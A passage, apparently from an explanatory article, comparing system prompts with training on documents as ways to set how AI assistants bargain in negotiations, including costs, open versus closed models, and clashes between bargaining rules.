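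| System prompt | Any company that deploys the model | About 0.4 cents per negotiation |

A company with one kind of negotiation therefore has little reason to use documents. It can put its rule in the prompt and correct it the same day if it is wrong. Documents make more sense for a developer whose customers deploy the same model in thousands of situations, often without saying how it should bargain.

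Outsiders can do more with open models than with closed ones. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an open 8-billion-parameter assistant on documents by adding a small adapter. Starting from an open base model would also require turning it into an assistant, which in this design takes four times as much computation as training on the documents. Customers of a closed model can't change its pretraining, and they usually can't find out which bargaining documents it included.

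A deployer's prompt also affects only one side of the negotiation. A developer that taught every copy of its model the same rule could prevent clashes between demands for an equal split and demands based on outside options, but only when both owners use that model and keep its default rule.
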